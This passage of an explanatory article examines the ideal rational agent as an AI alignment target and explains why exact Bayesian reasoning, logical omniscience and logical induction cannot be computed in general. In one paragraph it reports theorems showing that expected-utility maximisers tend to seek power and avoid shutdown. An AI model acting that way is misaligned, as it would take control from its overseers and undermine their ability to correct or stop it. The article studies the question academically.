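# Ideal rationality as a target for AI alignment, and why it cannot be computed

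## The ideal rational agent as something to align AI to

An ideal rational agent is a theoretical reasoner that makes no logical mistakes, learns from evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes, and always chooses the act with the best expected result. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have compared real decisions with this ideal for about a century, and AI researchers adopted it as a picture of what a perfected machine would do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines AI alignment as the technical project of making an AI system act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. This project needs an alignment target, the standard of reasoning or behaviour that designers try to make the system meet. The ideal rational agent is one candidate, but no physical machine can be such an agent in general, so a machine built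 to this standard could at best come near it.

### The three parts of the ideal

The first part is expected-utility maximisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to lug around is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. These numbers are utilities: they measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, on a scale that is hers alone. The expected utility of an act $A$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes $o$, each weighted by its probability given the act:

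$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. An ideal agent makes every choice this way, however many acts and outcomes there are.

Her 0.6 is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Conditionalisation is the rule for changing credences. When the agent learns $E$ and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition $X$ is

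$$Cr'(X)=\frac{Cr(X\cap E)}{Cr(E)}$$

In other words, she drops every possibility that $E$ rules out and scales up her credences in the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. The resulting distribution is the posterior. Suppose the walker now hears a "dry" forecast from a station that gives one before 20% of wet days and 90% of dry days. Her prior credence in hearing that forecast was 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, and rain accounted for 0.12 of it. Her posterior credence in rain is therefore 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 7.5, and she should leave it.

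Logical omniscience is harder to notice, because it comes along with the axioms of probability. Those axioms require that no credence be negative, that the credences in all the possibilities sum to 1, and that the credence in a proposition be the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them. It follows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out, that the agent must give every logical truth credence 1. Likewise she can never be less confident of a consequence than of what entails it:

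$$Cr(T)=1 \text{ for every logical truth } T; \qquad \text{if } A \text{ entails } B, \text{ then } Cr(A)\le Cr(B)$$

This affects how agents act. Suppose the walker, before she hears the forecast, has a friend who will come and hold an umbrella over her at the first drop of rain, provided that 8,633 is a prime number. If she has not tried the division, she might give that a credence of 0.5. Leaving her own umbrella is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so she goes without it. But 8,633 is 89 × 97. This follows from arithmetic she already accepts, so an ideal agent in her place would give the friend's help zero credence and carry an umbrella. The two have the same evidence and utilities, but they act differently because the walker has not worked out whether 8,633 is prime.

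### Why anyone would aim a machine at it

The main arguments for this ideal are coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent departing from it harms itself by its own standards. Credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms, and preferences are coherent if they obey the axioms of expected-utility theory. The oldest kind of coherence argument is the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and we assume that its credences set the prices at which it will bet, it will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to collect $100. Agents that update by some rule other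 than conditionalisation can be trapped in a similar way, though the bookmaker has to spread the bets over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three wagers, the last of which has to be made after the other two, that together cost the agent two cents however things turn out.

Money pumps do the same for preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It ends up with A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

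Representation theorems are more ambitious. They show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) laid down four axioms for preferences over lotteries. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), if it prefers A to B and B to C then it prefers A to C (transitivity), a small enough chance of a bad outcome never outweighs a real gain (continuity), and whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to which it prefers (independence). They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage (1954) did not take probabilities as given. He derived both a utility function and a unique probability function from preferences over acts that satisfy his own,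 longer list of axioms.

Alignment researchers took these results further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a tradition, running from Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 through Yudkowsky's, which assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would act as expected-utility maximisers and therefore treated alignment as the problem of aligning such a maximiser. This prediction becomes an argument for making the ideal a target if one adds the premise that designers should work from the start with an ideal that machines will reach anyway.

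The prediction is weaker than it looks, mainly because agents may not need complete preferences. Thornley (2023), whose argument Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse, observed that an agent with gaps in its preferences escapes the money pump if it refuses any offer worse than something it has already turned down. Many decision theorists require only that an agent *could* fill its gaps without violating the other axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), also lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Even where the arguments for coherence succeed, they show only that an incoherent agent loses out when someone is around to exploit it. They do not show that coherence is worth the computation it requires, which may use more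 resources than the agent would otherwise lose.

The second reason for aiming at the ideal is mainly an engineering one. An ideal agent's behaviour depends only on its prior, its evidence, its utility function and the acts open to it. Theorists can therefore prove things about it without knowing what hardware or training method will produce it, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take to be the original appeal of expected-utility analyses. The hope is that a designer could prove an agent safe before anyone switched it on. However, some of the existing theorems are alarming, because they show that for a wide range of utility functions, a maximiser seeks power over its environment and avoids shutdown. Such proofs also establish only an agent's general properties. To predict which act it will choose in a particular case, someone would have to carry out much the same calculation as the agent.

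### Two other targets, and the missing utility function

Designers could aim for a human standard instead of an ideal one. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) adopts a classification that separates reasoning from behaviour and human standards from rational ones. A system aligned to human reasoning would think as people do, which would make it familiar and perhaps easier to explain. But people misjudge probabilities and change their choices when a question is reworded, and a faithful copy would do the same. The ideal agent follows the rational standard, so it departs from human practice where the two conflict.

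Learning human values is a different target, since it concerns what the system pursues and leaves open how it reasons. The two can be combined, and a designer might want an ideal reasoner whose utility function matches what people value. The utility function has to come from somewhere, because the ideal doesn't specify any ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory calls it a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which desires are appropriate. In the umbrella case, changing the utilities can reverse the advice even if the chance of rain stays at 0.6 and the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order. If the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. The theory gives no reason to prefer either set of numbers, and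 it would also allow an agent to assign 10 to other people getting soaked. Since even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function, knowing only that a machine maximises expected utility tells us very little about what it will do.

So perfect rationality would not amount to alignment even if someone could build it. The rest of the difficulty is that nobody can.

### The vocabulary of computational limits

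Two yes-or-no facts about the world make four possible states, and thirty make more than a billion. An agent that, like the walker, kept a table with a column for every state would run out of memory long before it could describe a kitchen. A cleverer method might avoid writing out the table, so this does not prove that the ideal is out of reach. Proofs that no such method exists, or that one probably doesn't, come from the theory of computation.

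An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) calls a problem computable if a computing device can solve it "in principle". A problem is uncomputable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, however much time and memory the machine has. Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that such problems exist. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever stop running.

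Computable problems differ enormously in how much computation they require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. For an input of size 100, an algorithm that needs $n^2$ steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs $2^n$ steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

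The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw with a misleading pattern, which may take a painstaking search to assemble, though anyone can see at a glance whether the finished puzzle fits. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. #P (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems, which ask, for example, how many arrangements of the pieces fit instead of whether any does. #P matters for Bayesian reasoning because a probability is a kind of weighted count. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes many problems of planning against an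 opponent, which ask whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game.

"Intractable" describes computable problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is believed to exist. The term refers to the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most instances that come up in practice are easy. Claims of intractability also rest on unproven assumptions, while proofs of uncomputability do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that P ≠ NP is a famous conjecture, and the separation of several other classes is also open.

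### The argument against the target

With these terms, the case against relying on the ideal for safety runs as follows.

1. The target is the ideal rational agent.
2. No physical system can compute, in general, what that agent computes.
3. Real systems can therefore only approximate it.
4. Safety results proved for the ideal need not hold for the approximation.
5. So reaching for the ideal does not by itself give safety.

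Step 2 needs the words "in general" because anyone can do the umbrella calculation by hand. The argument must therefore prove that the agent's own work of updating and choosing is, in general, uncomputable or intractable. Some versions fall short of this, including one reported by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi. It reasons from Gödel's theorems and the halting problem that machines will never be able to solve some problems, so the pursuit of perfect rationality is arguably futile. But an unanswerable question in mathematics doesn't hinder an agent whose decisions never depend on it.

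Step 4 is the disputed step, though it is modest because it allows that some safety properties are robust under approximation, meaning that an agent which departs slightly from the ideal loses them only slightly. The umbrella example suggests why robustness might hold in some cases and fail in others. A real system's approximation error is the gap between what it believes or does and what the ideal agent would believe or do. With the original utilities, suppose the ideal credence in rain is 0.51 and a real agent arrives at 0.49. It wrongly leaves the umbrella and loses 0.1 units of expected utility. Now suppose that getting wet would be a catastrophe worth −1,000,000, that the ideal credence in rain is 0.01, and that the real agent rounds this down to zero and leaves the umbrella. The error in credence is half as large as before, but the expected loss is close to 10,000 units.

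## Logical omniscience

The walker in the umbrella example could have found out in a minute that 8,633 is not prime. Some other facts of arithmetic are too hard for any machine to compute. Let $S$ be the sentence "the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is a 7". The definition of pi determines whether $S$ is true, but known methods of finding the digit would take at least about $10^{100}$ steps. A sensible person with no way to predict the digit gives $S$ a credence of about 0.1. MacFie (2017) uses the same digit as an example in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. He adds that someone who knew only that the digit was odd would naturally spread their credence evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives $S$ a credence of 0.2. An ideal rational agent gives $S$ a credence of either 1 or 0 from the start.

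### Two routes to omniscience

Philosophers met this problem in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Write $Kp$ for "the agent knows that $p$". The standard systems contain two principles:

$$\text{Distribution: } K(p\to q)\to(Kp\to Kq)$$

$$\text{Necessitation: if } p \text{ is a theorem, then so is } Kp$$

Distribution means that an agent that knows both a conditional and its "if" part also knows its "then" part. Necessitation means that the agent knows the theorems of logic. If $p$ entails $q$, then $p\to q$ is a theorem, so the agent knows it by necessitation, and if the agent also knows $p$, it knows $q$ by distribution. Let $p$ be the axioms needed to calculate pi, and let $q$ be whichever of $S$ and its negation is true. An agent that knows the axioms therefore knows the digit.

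The usual interpretation of these systems gives the same result. An agent counts as knowing whatever is true in every possible world consistent with its information. The digits of pi are the same in every possible world, so the agent counts as knowing all of them. Some logicians respond by adding "impossible worlds", in which logical falsehoods can be true.

The probability axioms lead to omniscience more directly, since they never let a sentence have more credence than its consequences. Logically equivalent sentences are consequences of each other, so they must get the same credence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how strange this is using the digits of pi. If $S$ is a true claim about those digits, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies $S$, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of $S$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. They trace the problem to a difference between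 two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who is unsure how a hidden coin landed has to look at it, but someone who is unsure what a known program will output can become less unsure just by thinking for longer. Conditionalisation changes credences only when new evidence comes in, so it cannot help the second person.

### What omniscience costs to compute

The simplest case is a language with $n$ atomic sentences and the words "and", "or" and "not". A sentence is a tautology if it is true in all $2^n$ rows of its truth table. A single row in which it is false proves that it isn't one, and that row is quick to check, so recognising non-tautologies is in NP. Recognising tautologies is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, which puts it in the class coNP. It follows from a theorem Stephen Cook published in 1971 that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as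 every other problem in coNP. A polynomial-time method for solving it would prove that P = NP. Checking every row at a billion rows a second would take more than 36 years for 60 atomic sentences and 38 million years for 80.

Giving every tautology credence 1 is only this hard if the agent reserves credence 1 for tautologies, as an open-minded agent would before seeing any evidence. Anyone could then test whether a sentence is a tautology by checking whether the agent's credence in it is 1, so computing these credences is at least as hard as the coNP-complete problem of recognizing tautologies. An agent that is already certain whether each atomic sentence is true can quickly work out whether any compound sentence is true, but it also gives credence 1 to many claims for which it has no evidence. Credences in sentences that are not tautologies can be harder still to compute. If the agent treats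 the atomic sentences as independent tosses of a fair coin, its credence in a compound sentence is the fraction of truth-table rows in which the sentence is true. Finding that fraction is a #P-hard counting problem, of a kind that also arises in Bayesian networks.

The ideal credences for arithmetic are uncomputable. No program gives credence 1 to every sentence that the standard axioms (Peano arithmetic) prove and 0 to every sentence that they refute. If a program did, the sentences with credence above 1/2 would form a computable set that contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. No such set exists, which is what it means for the provable and refutable sentences to be computably inseparable ("recursively inseparable" in older books).

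1. Suppose that $F$ exists, and write a program $D$ that contains a copy of $F$. By a standard technique, $D$ can also construct a sentence about itself, $s$ = "$D$ prints 1".
2. $D$ runs $F$ on $s$. If the credence is above 1/2, $D$ prints 0. Otherwise it prints 1.
3. If $D$ prints 1, the record of its run can be turned into a proof of $s$, so $F$ gave $s$ credence 1. But then $D$ would have printed 0.
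4. If $D$ prints 0, the record refutes $s$, so $F$ gave $s$ credence 0. But then $D$ would have printed 1.

The argument also applies to credences between 0 and 1. Suppose a program $F$ gives each sentence of arithmetic a credence, however roughly, and $D$ is built from $F$. The credence $F$ gives $s$ will be wrong by at least 1/2. An agent that bets by these credences will either accept 50 cents for a ticket that is sure to pay a dollar or pay 50 cents for one that is sure to pay nothing. Yet $s$ is easy to settle by running $D$, which takes only slightly longer than running $F$. Somebody could add the right answer to $F$ by hand, but the corrected program would be wrong about a new sentence constructed in the same way.

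This shows that the agent's own credences are uncomputable, as step 2 of the argument against the target requires. However, $s$ is a contrived sentence, and the proof does not show how often an agent would encounter such sentences in practice.

How uncomputable the ideal credences are depends on what the agent must be certain of. The logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982) studied credences that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic, including truths that the axioms don't prove. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can even define such credences. A formula that did so would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

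If the agent only has to be certain of the theorems, the credences become computable in the limit. One goes through all the sentences in order and adds each to a list, or adds its negation if the list so far refutes it. No program can confirm that a refutation doesn't exist, but it can proceed as if there is none and go back if it finds one, and its output for any given sentence will eventually stop changing. Giving 1 to the sentences on the finished list and 0 to the rest yields coherent credences. A weighted average of the credences from several such lists yields credences between 0 and 1, which conditionalisation can then change.

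No one can tell at any stage how close the current verdict is to the final one. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", and they prove that nothing better is possible. Any computable and coherent credences over arithmetic would let us compute a complete, consistent extension of the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. So being certain about everything, which worked as a shortcut for atomic sentences, doesn't work here.

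### Weaker requirements and a defence of the strong one

Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. On this view, a person's credence in $A$ may exceed her credence in $B$ until she knows that $A$ implies $B$. This allows a credence of 0.1 in $S$. She knows that the digit is exactly one of ten, so her ten credences must sum to 1, but they would also do so if she gave 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't determine which credences to have before the person has a proof.

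Daniel Garber (1983) tried to solve a related problem about old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, and still counted it as strong evidence for the theory once they saw that the theory explained it. An ideal agent couldn't have learned this, because it would always have known what the theory entailed. Garber therefore treated "theory $T$ entails evidence $E$" as an extra atomic sentence that the agent can be unsure about. The main restriction is that an agent certain of $T$, and certain that $T$ entails $E$, must also be certain of $E$. Garber's agent can make logical discoveries, but it still has to know every tautology in the extended language, which requires solving the same coNP-complete problem. It can also give $S$ almost any credence.

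Gaifman tried to limit which sentences the agent has to deal with. In his work with Snir, credences count as definable if a formula defines them for simple sentences about observations. Mercier and colleagues reply that such definable credences no longer cover arithmetic, which leaves out sentences like $S$. In a 2004 paper, Gaifman gave the agent a limited stock of sentences and required it to respect only the logical relations it could establish with limited deduction. Coherence over a small stock is easy to compute, but adding sentences can reveal that the old credences were incoherent, and the agent then needs a principle for revising them.

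Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argued that an account of knowledge should consider how much computation an answer requires. We know the largest known prime because a fast algorithm writes out its digits. We don't know the next prime after it, even though a slow search would eventually find it. The same distinction explains why we can be said to know the third digit of pi but not the $10^{100}$th. This distinction doesn't supply a credence for $S$, because complexity theory classifies families of questions, and for any single question there is a fast program that just prints the right answer.

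MacFie concludes that we should evaluate methods over a family of questions. One way is to use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a credence and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose the questions ask whether various far digits of pi are 7s, a tenth of them are, and no fast method can tell which. Answering 0.1 every time gives an average score of 0.09, while answering 0 gives 0.10 and answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The lower score is a reason to prefer 0.1, and neither Hacking nor Garber provides such a reason. That reason depends on which family we place the question in, and MacFie accepts that this choice is partly subjective.

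Declan Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that ideal rationality does require logical omniscience, and that our more lenient everyday judgements are compatible with this because they allow for human limits. The uncomputability results don't refute him, since he doesn't claim that anyone can meet the standard, and whether an unreachable norm still applies is a separate question. But the standard is a poor guide to single cases. Suppose the digit is a 7, so that the ideal credence in $S$ is 1. Someone who gives $S$ 0.9 on a hunch is closer to the ideal than someone who gives it 0.1. Closeness to the ideal becomes a useful measure only over many questions, where hunches do worse overall.

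### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most developed attempt to describe good credences in logical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. They start from the Dutch book argument and weaken it. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the agent doesn't can win a sure profit, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every bookmaker. Their logical inductor only has to be safe from bookmakers whose strategies a program can compute efficiently.

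In a market that stays open forever, every sentence has a price between 0 and 1 dollar on each day $n$, which is the reasoner's credence in that sentence on that day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover gradually publishes its results. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

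The traders are programs. On day $n$, a trader can compute for a number of steps polynomial in $n$ before it places orders to buy or sell shares. The size of an order has to vary continuously with the prices, because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and its shares are too cheap, and at any other price it is false and they are too expensive. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, but if its orders change continuously, there is some price at which it does neither.

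To value a trader's holdings, one considers every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that the published theorems don't yet rule out. Many of these assignments are impossible worlds, with contradictions that the prover hasn't reached. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed bound while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof is published, and makes 50 cents a day from then on. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

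Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each one a limited budget, and combines their orders, with smaller weights for traders later in the list. Each day it finds prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and since it can't, no single trader can.

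Most of the consequences hold because a trader could exploit any market in which they failed. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then make 10 cents on every share. In the limit, therefore, theorems have a price of 1, refutable sentences have a price of 0, and all prices obey the probability axioms. The limit is logically omniscient, so no program can compute it, although a program can compute the prices for any given day.

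A much cruder method, which gives every sentence credence 0 and changes this to 1 when a proof appears, would also give every theorem credence 1 in the limit. A logical inductor can also learn patterns before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough $n$, the inductor will have high credence by day $n$ that the program gives one of these three outputs on the $n$th input, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer.

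A trader has time to compute the $n$th digit of pi by day $n$, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. If no available strategy can predict these digits, the price on day $n$ of "the $n$th of them is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This limit matches the sensible person's credence, and it excludes a price of 91 cents in the long run, which Hacking's rule does not.

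### No guarantees by any given date

The weakness is that this holds only "in the long run", and no program can compute how long that is. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin of error, and compute a date after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking for a price outside the margin after the computed date. One search must succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below 1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no such program exists.

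The criterion also doesn't constrain prices over any finite stretch of time. Changing the prices on finitely many days changes a trader's winnings by a bounded amount, so a logical inductor could set arbitrary prices for its first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion. On any given day, even the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, and so to infinitely many theorems. For $S$, the theory guarantees that the price will eventually reach 0 or 1, but it doesn't specify when, or what the price should be before then.

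Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. They also note that the algorithm can't select which questions to work on. An agent with a deadline would need to direct it towards a conjecture that matters for a decision, and there is no obvious way to do this.

MacFie's more basic objection to betting on all of arithmetic is that a bet on a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute never pays out. Logical induction partly avoids this by valuing combinations of shares. Suppose the axioms prove "$A$ or $B$" but settle neither $A$ nor $B$. Ten shares of $A$ at 20 cents and ten of $B$ at 30 cents cost 5 dollars, and once "$A$ or $B$" is proved, they are worth at least 10 dollars in every world consistent with the proof. A trader can therefore exploit incoherent prices, though nobody ever collects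 the money. This is a good argument for keeping the two prices coherent, but a weaker one for any particular price of $A$.

Recent work has not replaced the theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the question of what credence to give an unproved statement. The survey raises this question when discussing programs that cooperate only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed budget. Such programs treat a near-certainty and a wild guess alike if both are unproved. Mercier and colleagues still consider it an open problem to define a single computable probability function that learns logic. They suggest requiring an agent to be certain of $B$ only if it has learned both $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$. This requirement is close to Garber's rule, and on its own it would again leave the credence in $S$ almost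 entirely unconstrained.

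## Why exact Bayesian updating cannot be computed in general

The rule for conditionalisation is short, but to use it an agent needs $Cr(X\cap E)$ and $Cr(E)$, and each of these is a sum over many possibilities. The direct method is to list every possibility and add up the credences. For 400 days of weather, each wet or dry, the walker would have to list $2^{400}$ possible histories, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, used physical limits on speed and memory to estimate that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations on 10<sup>90</sup> bits since the big bang. That is too few operations to read the walker's list once, and a list for only 300 days would already be too big to store.

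However, she doesn't need the table. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. If her credence in rain on one day is $r$, her credence in rain on the next is $0.7r+0.3(1-r)$, so she can get from day 1 to day 400 by doing this calculation 399 times. Lloyd's limit doesn't apply to shortcuts like this one.

### Hiding a logic problem in a network

The walker's weather model is a simple Bayesian network, a compact way to store probabilities for many variables at once. Each variable has a node, with arrows coming in from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. It also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. For 400 yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, 3,200 numbers are enough. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete history. The difficulty is computing the probability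 of a single variable from the tables.

Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that no polynomial-time method does this for every network, unless P = NP. He did it by turning a known NP-complete problem into a question about a network. One such problem is 3SAT, which asks whether there is any way to make a certain kind of formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins up to three atomic sentences, or their negations, with "or". A University of Illinois lecture gives this example:

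$$(X\lor Y\lor Z)\land(X\lor\lnot Y\lor\lnot Z)\land(X\lor W\lor Y)$$

The formula becomes a network as follows.

1. Each of $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ gets a node with no parents, which is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin. All 16 assignments of true and false are then equally likely.
2. Each clause gets a node whose parents are the atoms in it. Its table has eight rows. Seven of them make the clause true and get probability 1, and the other gets 0.
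3. An output node is true exactly when all the clause nodes are true. (For a long formula, a chain of nodes combines the clauses two at a time, because one node with a hundred parents would need a table with $2^{100}$ rows.)
4. The question for the algorithm is how probable it is that the output is true.

All eight assignments with $X$ true satisfy this formula, as do three of the eight with $X$ false, so the probability is 11/16. For a formula with $n$ atoms, the probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula can be true, so a fast algorithm for calculating probabilities in networks would also solve 3SAT quickly. Calculating these probabilities is therefore NP-hard. Multiplying the exact probability by $2^n$ gives the number of satisfying assignments, so exact calculation is also #P-hard.

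Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula can be hard even when finding one is easy. Making every atom true satisfies any formula that doesn't contain the word "not", but Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is intractable. An agent can therefore easily tell that something is possible and still have no feasible way to calculate how probable it is.

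If the four atoms are switches and the output node is a light, an ideal agent that sees the light come on raises its credence that switch $X$ is on from 1/2 to 8/11, because $X$ is on in eight of the eleven settings that turn on the light. Anyone can check this by hand for four switches, but with four hundred the agent would have to compare two enormous counts. Step 2 of the argument against the target relies on this kind of result.

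### Approximate probabilities

A real agent would usually be content with a probability that is nearly right. "Nearly right" can mean within a fixed amount of the truth, such as 0.01 (absolute error), or within a fixed factor of it, such as 2 (relative error). It also matters whether the agent has evidence to take into account. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, brings together the results, which for networks in general are these:

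| | Within a fixed amount | Within a fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any evidence | Efficient, by sampling | NP-hard |
| Probability given evidence | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The efficient case works like an opinion poll. The agent tosses a coin for each node without parents, then sets every other node at random according to its table, and notes whether the output came out true. It does this $N$ times and takes the fraction of runs in which it did. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a number of runs that is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$:

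$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 runs, however many nodes the network has.

Guaranteeing an absolute error of at most 0.01 isn't enough when small probabilities matter. The walker who rounded a 0.01 chance of catastrophe down to zero was within that margin, and it lowered her expected utility by almost 10,000 units. A limit on relative error would have prevented this, because zero is not within any fixed factor of 0.01. But such a limit is hard to guarantee. An estimate within a fixed factor of the truth must be zero exactly when the truth is zero, so an algorithm that always produced one would solve 3SAT. Sampling can still estimate small probabilities that aren't too small, but getting within 10% of a one-in-a-million probability with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 million runs.

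Evidence makes even absolute error hard to control. An agent that answers 1/2 to every question is never wrong by more than 1/2, without computing anything. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any smaller error for probabilities given evidence, unless P = NP. The reason is that we could use such an algorithm to search for a setting of the switches that turns on the light.

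We use the supposed algorithm to estimate the probability that $X$ is on, given that the light is on. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the true probability is above 0, so some working setting has $X$ on, and we fix $X$ on. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true probability is below 1, so some working setting has $X$ off, and we fix $X$ off. Repeating this for each remaining switch gives a complete setting, which is quick to test. If it doesn't turn on the light, no setting does. The supposed algorithm would therefore solve 3SAT. Kwisthout reports that the proof needs only one piece of evidence and three parents per node, and that randomised algorithms can't produce such estimates efficiently either unless they can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

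Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use a poll when there is evidence, but it becomes impractical when the evidence is improbable. The agent runs the network as before and discards every run that doesn't match what it has observed. If the evidence has probability $p$, the agent keeps only one run in $1/p$ on average. Even ordinary evidence can be very improbable. Any particular sequence of forty fair coin tosses has probability $2^{-40}$, so the agent would need about 10<sup>12</sup> runs for each one it can use. Collecting 18,400 usable runs at a billion runs a second would take about 230 days.

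An agent might also act on samples from its posterior without calculating any probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a note from the Princeton LIPS research group, points out that some distributions can be sampled efficiently even though nobody can calculate them efficiently. This doesn't help with the switches, because a single sample from the posterior, given that the light is on, would be a setting that works, so sampling is at least as hard as finding one. Other ways of asking for less don't help much either. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several commonly used weaker guarantees, which practitioners hoped would make approximate counting efficient, don't make it efficient in the complexity theorist's sense.

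Sampling does better if the network contains no near-certainties. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, point out that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If the entries in each table are all of similar size, and there are only a few pieces of evidence, sampling methods can estimate the posterior efficiently. The switch network doesn't meet the condition on table entries because its tables consist of 0s and 1s. Neither does any model with strict rules, such as one in which an engine never runs without fuel. Sampling time can also grow exponentially with the number of pieces of evidence, and an agent with a camera has far more than a few.

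### Best explanations and treewidth

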